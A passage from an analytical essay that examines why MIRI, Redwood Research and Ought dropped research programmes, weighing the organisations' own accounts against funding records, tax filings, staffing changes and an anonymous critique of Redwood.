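This worry was also hindering the research. Soares and other researchers noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. They would also spend less time on exposition. Soares doubted that outsiders would lose much, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

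He still expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. Outsiders can't give useful feedback on work they haven't seen. MIRI would have fewer chances to try out potential recruits, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved their money. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but thought MIRI would probably suffer most of the other harms in full.

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks but didn't discuss what would happen if the programme failed. He expected MIRI to release its ideas eventually if they worked, but under the policy nobody had much reason to release ideas that hadn't worked. Other researchers could spend years on something MIRI had already tried. I think this was the policy's most serious drawback.

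Soares thought the argument about dangerous ideas mattered less if powerful AI was close, because MIRI's insights would then have little time to influence how anyone built it. MIRI's leaders now think powerful AI may well be close, so by their own reasoning, publishing what they tried is probably less risky than it was in 2018. Someone would still have to write it up, though, and may think other work is more urgent.

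### The December 2020 announcement

In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon, and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually help with every basic alignment problem. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it said that progress had been slow and that its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to looking for something more promising.

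In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there". He was describing how the two of them wanted to spend their time, and didn't report a proof that the approach was impossible or an experiment that had ruled it out.

Soares was unsure why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Poor execution is plausible, if only because MIRI had trouble hiring. About a year into its plan to hire ten researchers, it had a net gain of two.

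MIRI gave up the programme partly because of its deadline, the arrival of very powerful AI. Soares thought researchers should drop alignment work that was going too slowly and switch to something with a real chance of being ready in time. To take invented numbers, a programme that covers 5% of the necessary ground each year needs 20 years. Leaders who expect powerful AI in 30 years should probably carry on, while leaders who expect it in ten should look for something faster, even if they all agree about whether the theory is sound. Soares gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how slow the work was or how soon he thought it had to succeed.

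The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where groups of researchers lived and worked together. MIRI believed this led to faster feedback and more changes of direction, and it considered the shift away from the 2017 programme the biggest of those changes.

MIRI told its newsletter subscribers that it was scaling back the research described in the 2018 update, and it continued to publish on agent foundations. The announcement singled out two pieces of that work. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how an observer divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on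 agent foundations, and MIRI staff corrected them at the time. The mistake is understandable, because people also use "agent foundations" loosely for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up, which would include the 2017 programme.

### From a new approach to a new purpose

MIRI doesn't seem to have dropped the 2017 programme to make room for policy work. In December 2020 it was considering whether to house a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the programme forward in another form. All of these options involved more technical research. In 2018 Soares had insisted that MIRI was not doing outreach, partly because so many people worried about AI were already doing it.

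During 2021 and 2022, MIRI searched for a better plan and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. MIRI (2024) referred to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in those years, which also reduced its need for donations. It does not appear to have found a technical approach that its leaders wanted to make its main focus.

Their outlook changed further in 2023, when GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected and politicians and the public took the risk of human extinction more seriously than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). At the start of 2024, MIRI ranked policy and communication above research. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was what it did best in the longer term.

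Time pressure influenced both decisions. In 2020 the leaders gave up on one programme and looked for another technical approach, but by 2024 they doubted that anyone's approach would be ready in time. That later doubt has little bearing on whether an alternative to gradient descent could work, because it applies equally to research they had never tried. They had also been pessimistic about other groups' proposals in 2020, and the failure of their own programme hadn't made them more hopeful about those.

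In June 2024, three and a half years after ending the 2017 programme, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI first considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella.

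MIRI evidently did not disown the research, since it praised the team's "stellar work". In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for more than a month, and he had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision.

MIRI's remaining research moved towards technical governance, the technical questions involved in regulating AI. In April 2024 MIRI was recruiting for a new team in this area. By June the team had commented on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and on a proposal by four senators. That December, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote in a comment on a post by Roko (2024) that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". For 2025 MIRI planned to hire more communications specialists and technical governance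 researchers.

In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee gave the personal opinion that agent foundations was "a slam dunk at the time", because many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. When MIRI announced large donations in 2026, alignment research was no longer its main work.

### What outsiders can learn from a private failure

Soares and Yudkowsky knew far more about the 2017 programme than anyone outside MIRI. They had helped to invent it and had asked other people to join, so they had good reason to want it to succeed and no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Their loss of hope therefore probably means that something had gone wrong with the programme.

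But outsiders can't tell what it was. Soares couldn't either, and he had no clear test because he measured progress by how much less confused he felt. MIRI had also warned in 2017 that most of what it tried wouldn't work, so a failure was likely even if the theory was sound, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it was. Someone who wants to build an alternative to gradient descent should be a little discouraged that a dedicated group gave up, but can't tell which versions of the idea to avoid.

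Shlegeris worked on the programme before he helped to start Redwood. He mentions it on the podcast with Greenblatt only as research that MIRI had "kind of given up on" by the time Redwood began, and doesn't explain why.

Publication would have let other people look for the cause, though they might not have found it. Readers of *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* could dispute Redwood's explanations and try the worst failure it reported on a different model. If MIRI considered its ideas too dangerous to publish, it could have asked a few trusted outsiders to study them in confidence and say publicly whether the theory looked broken. Soares had suggested in 2018 that MIRI might share some findings with selected groups. MIRI doesn't seem to have published any such independent assessment.

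### Redwood's unpublished theory

Greenblatt's early work at Redwood on the theory of relaxed adversarial training also disappeared, though without a policy of secrecy. He still considers it "kind of reasonable" to have worked for a while without using a model. Shlegeris remembers that period as a "glorious, optimistic time" for AI safety research.

Neither of them says what obstacle they ran into. They discuss the work in only a few sentences of a podcast, more than three years later, so outsiders know even less about why it failed than about why MIRI's programme did. The missing explanation probably matters less here, because Redwood never made the theory its main focus, and researchers often try an idea for a while and write nothing about it. In September 2022 Redwood still wanted to test simple forms of the method on models, so the lack of theoretical progress evidently hadn't convinced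 Redwood that the method was unsound.

Theoretical work is especially easy to lose like this. Redwood's injury classifier disappointed, but it still produced failure rates and search times that other people could examine. When a theory stalls, the researchers may have only notes and half-finished arguments, which are tedious to explain and earn them little credit. Soares thought MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to outsiders for much the same reason, so MIRI might have published very little about its failure even without the policy. But Greenblatt seems free to tell anyone who asks what went wrong with his theory, whereas people who worked on MIRI's programme may still have to keep the details to themselves.

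## Funding, staffing and competition as other explanations

Most of the reasons given so far come from the people who made the decisions, who might prefer not to mention a shortage of money or the loss of good staff to a rival. Grant announcements and tax filings, which provide a check on these accounts, show no sign that a shortage of money drove the changes at Ought or MIRI. At Redwood, it was probably a minor factor. Staffing mattered more, mainly because it affected how well Redwood did its research.

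### Ought and MIRI

Ought's funding was growing when its experiments ended. Open Philanthropy supported it in November 2019 and again in January 2020, the month Ought published its film-review results. The two grants came to about $2.6 million, five times the 2018 grant that had helped Ought get started. The January announcement still described Ought as a group researching factored cognition, but the money was for general support, so Ought could spend it on other work. If funding influenced the move to Elicit, it probably did so by making Ought secure enough to try a new kind of work.

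Ought doesn't seem to have been short of money later either. Cause IQ, a website that compiles tax data on nonprofits, lists revenue of $5.1 million and expenses of $3.1 million in a filing dated February 2023, a few months before Elicit became a separate company. Revenue fell to $2.2 million in the 2024 filing, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, but by then most of the staff had moved to Elicit.

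MIRI reported good funding in the December 2020 post where it announced that its 2017 programme had failed. It had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker) and about $1.1 million from other donors. The total was roughly $1 million less than it expected to spend, but its spending was unusually high because it had moved staff during the pandemic. MIRI planned to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so it wasn't preparing for deep cuts.

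MIRI also decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter, preferring to approach donors when its plans were firmer. It would be unlikely to have waited if it had dropped its main programme for lack of money. The research setback affected both fundraising and staffing, since some people left because the new work suited them less well.

### Redwood's accounts

Redwood is the harder case, because its income and its staff both shrank dramatically. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives these figures from its tax filings:

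| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

The 13% fall in Redwood's revenue in 2022, which Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* calls "a relatively dramatic decline", is weak evidence that Redwood was short of money. Redwood got its first large grants in 2021 and had spent only a sixth of that year's revenue by the end of the year. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $10.7 million over 18 months. This grant had more than a year left to run when Shlegeris began to doubt interpretability that December.

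Redwood did suffer one serious loss at about that time. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) reports that the FTX Future Fund had granted Redwood $6.6 million that Redwood never received. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, a month before Shlegeris's doubts. The grant was worth about half of Redwood's spending that year.

The loss may well have made Redwood's leaders more willing to shrink the organization, but it doesn't explain why they turned against interpretability. They could have saved money by keeping a smaller interpretability team. Redwood ended 2022 with net assets worth about ten months of spending, received another $9.4 million in contributions in 2023, and spent nearly as much that year as in 2022. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss their reasons for leaving interpretability at length and don't mention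 a lack of money.

Redwood's revenue almost disappeared in 2024, after it had published its first control paper. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had seriously considered dissolving Redwood to work at AI companies, and they told staff who asked that their jobs weren't secure. People who may soon close an organisation have little reason to raise money for it, so the missing revenue may reflect their plans more than donors' opinions. Redwood also probably cut less research than the fall in expenses suggests. Until then it had run Constellation, a large office shared by several AI safety groups. In 2023 three of its managers drew part of their pay from a related organisation, which suggests that Constellation was becoming separate.

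### Growth and departures

Money does help explain Redwood's growth. It had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. Shlegeris remembers that funding was plentiful, talented people were becoming interested in AI safety, and FTX was near the height of its success. By mid-2022 Redwood had about 20 people, many of them interns. Intellispect lists 38 employees for 2022, which probably includes the staff who ran Constellation.

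The departures mostly followed the changes in research. Some people left because they were excited about interpretability and Redwood's leaders no longer were. Shlegeris wanted some of the others to go, and says he would tell people they could try to make the job work but he wasn't very optimistic. Around the time the leaders began to think about control, they also decided that Redwood had too many people and too little focus. At the low point, only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. When they recorded the podcast in 2025, Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time employees.

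ProPublica lists four well-paid researchers who left Redwood between June and November 2023. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the adversarial training team, left in June. By then Redwood had dropped that line of research, as one of its advisers said that spring in a reply to Omega.

### The anonymous critique

An anonymous account called Omega posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. At least two AI safety researchers wrote it, including one with more than four years' experience and one junior researcher. They thought signing it would be professionally unwise, and told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They had talked to current and former Redwood staff and to people who had spent time at Constellation. Some reviewers of the critique had seen Redwood's unpublished research.

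Omega estimated that the post took at least 50 hours to write. Redwood saw a draft and sent corrections, but Omega regretted that no other outsiders checked the final version. After publication, Omega made several changes, including removing an allegation about Constellation that concerned events elsewhere.

Omega mainly argued that Redwood had produced too little for the large amount of money it received. Its leaders had little experience of machine learning research, so they expanded projects that more experienced people would have recognised as unlikely to work. They then changed direction and let people go. Omega suspected that Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy had helped it get so much money so early.

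The critique is valuable partly because of its date. By the end of March 2023 it was reporting that Redwood had largely abandoned adversarial training and was moving away from interpretability, neither of which Redwood seems to have announced. Other evidence now supports several of its claims:

| Omega's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Redwood received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy | Grant announcements for 2021 and August 2022 add up to $20.1 million |
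| Redwood changed direction more than once | Shlegeris and Greenblatt confirm it |
| There were several rounds of layoffs, and around ten people left | Shlegeris confirms that many people left, some at his urging, but doesn't describe rounds of layoffs |
| Redwood lacked senior machine learning researchers | Shlegeris and Greenblatt admit to many errors of research judgement; an adviser defended Shlegeris's ability |
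| Redwood had close ties to Open Philanthropy | Tax filings list Holden Karnofsky as a board member, and later Ajeya Cotra; they don't cover the personal relationships that Omega also mentions |
| Redwood had an unhealthy work culture | Anonymous interviews only; Redwood disputed part of this |

The last claim is relevant to staffing because Omega knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity. Omega also said that Redwood's leaders didn't treat these problems as a priority, but Redwood denied this in private comments on the draft. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, also replied publicly, according to the LessWrong post *Critiques of Redwood Research*.

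### The replies

Omega had called the failure of Redwood's injury classifier "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make models robust against attack. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem and carried out the work badly. Omega agreed that the choice of problem wasn't at fault, but still thought Redwood should first have read more of the earlier research and looked for a new approach.

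Steinhardt also described Redwood's second attempt at adversarial training, which used simpler tasks than the earlier classifier project. The team stopped after making less progress than it wanted over several months, a decision he thought it should have been able to make after a month or two. Part of the delay came from not knowing the literature, since the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. The team therefore dropped this line of research because progress was slow, and inexperience was one reason it was slow. Steinhardt had worked on the project and was not a neutral judge, but he had no obvious reason to invent a failure he had helped to supervise.

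He disagreed with Omega about Shlegeris. He thought Shlegeris was worse than most people with machine learning doctorates at running experiments but much stronger on concepts. Some of Omega's contributors changed their minds about Shlegeris as a result. Another commenter thought that employers often demand doctorates for no good reason, but agreed that Redwood should have tried harder to hire people with machine learning experience, especially for adversarial training.

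The argument over the $20 million was about what to compare it with. Omega had written that no other nonprofit lab funded by Open Philanthropy received nearly as much. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million from the same funder while still a nonprofit, and that the big AI companies had raised hundreds of millions. The Omega member who replied hadn't known that OpenAI was once a nonprofit, and amended the post. But Omega maintained that academic and nonprofit groups were the right comparison.

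Omega preferred to compare Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, and put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much. But by Omega's own account, a third of Redwood's money paid for Constellation, which housed other organisations. Counting only the $6.6 million a year that went to Redwood's own work, the ratio is about 2.2.

But Omega may have underestimated Redwood's total funding. It knew of just over $21 million, including $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while Redwood's tax filings show contributions of $25.9 million by the end of 2022. ProPublica's summary of the filings doesn't list the donors who made up the difference.

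### Influence without cuts

A funder can influence research without cutting anyone's grant. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy when she asked the question that led Redwood to AI control, and she first appears on Redwood's board in the 2023 tax filing. Redwood might have been following its main funder's interests, but nothing suggests that its funding depended on the answer, and Shlegeris had been giving talks on much the same question for years. One of Omega's readers also defended having funders on the board as normal and responsible.

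Shlegeris still worries about money. On the podcast he says he is afraid to spend $1 million on a dataset for control research, even if it would be worth far more than that to Open Philanthropy. He is less sure of future funding than his friends there think he should be. Such caution could lead an organisation to avoid expensive projects even in a year when its income was healthy, and its accounts would not show the reason.

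### Competition for researchers

Competition with Anthropic for recruits helped push Redwood into overselling its first paper. Shlegeris thought at the time that Anthropic was presenting itself dishonestly to recruits, and felt he had to compete on those terms. He now thinks Redwood should have tried to attract people who cared about accuracy. This competition doesn't explain why Redwood later gave up adversarial training.

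Competition may have had a larger indirect effect. Redwood talked seriously with Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah about joining, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believes that a bigger Redwood would have worked much better with either of them. Perez, for instance, liked to publish quickly and might have kept the team away from very long projects. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running experiments in 2022 than he does now. Redwood also struggled to match companies' pay. Omega estimates that a fairly junior research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 at Redwood, while a comparable researcher at a company earned $200,000 to $500,000.

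If Shlegeris is right, competition contributed to the weak results, and those results led Redwood to change course. That would make poor execution a larger part of the explanation. Losing people to Anthropic doesn't seem to have directly caused either change. The clearest such loss in the tax filings is Fabien Roger, who stayed until July 2024, after Redwood had made both changes.

### Why these records can't settle the matter

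It is hard to date a decision precisely from annual accounts. A donor may warn an organisation months before a grant ends, so the organisation may change its plans before the accounts show a fall in revenue. An organisation may also lose a donor and then drop a project it already wanted to drop. At Redwood, the loss of the FTX grant and the doubts about interpretability came within weeks of each other, and only the people involved could say whether one influenced the other.

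The reasons that organisations give may also depend on what they think donors want to hear. An organisation has a reason to talk about new opportunities instead of failures if its donors punish failure, and it may exaggerate how much it learned if they reward candour. Redwood's donors gave generously in 2023, after it had publicly admitted to overstating its results. But Karnofsky sat on its board and had criticised the paper himself, so its main funder would have known about the problem anyway. Redwood is therefore a poor guide to how a more distant donor would react.

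The public cases are also not a fair sample of abandoned research. Omega estimated that writing up a project takes 10–20% of the time spent on it, and an organisation that has run out of money can't easily pay for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that findings end 40 research lines and a lack of money or staff ends 60. If researchers publish an explanation for half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public record contains 20 lines from the first and six from the second. Findings would then account for 77% of the public cases but 40% of all cases.

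Even a well-funded organisation can stop work without telling anyone. Omega believed that Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research, and thought it had less need to because Open Philanthropy could already see its plans. Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" nearly went unreported too. All three organisations had Open Philanthropy's support and survived the end of the research they dropped. A group that closed when its only grant ran out would probably have left no podcast or retrospective to examine.
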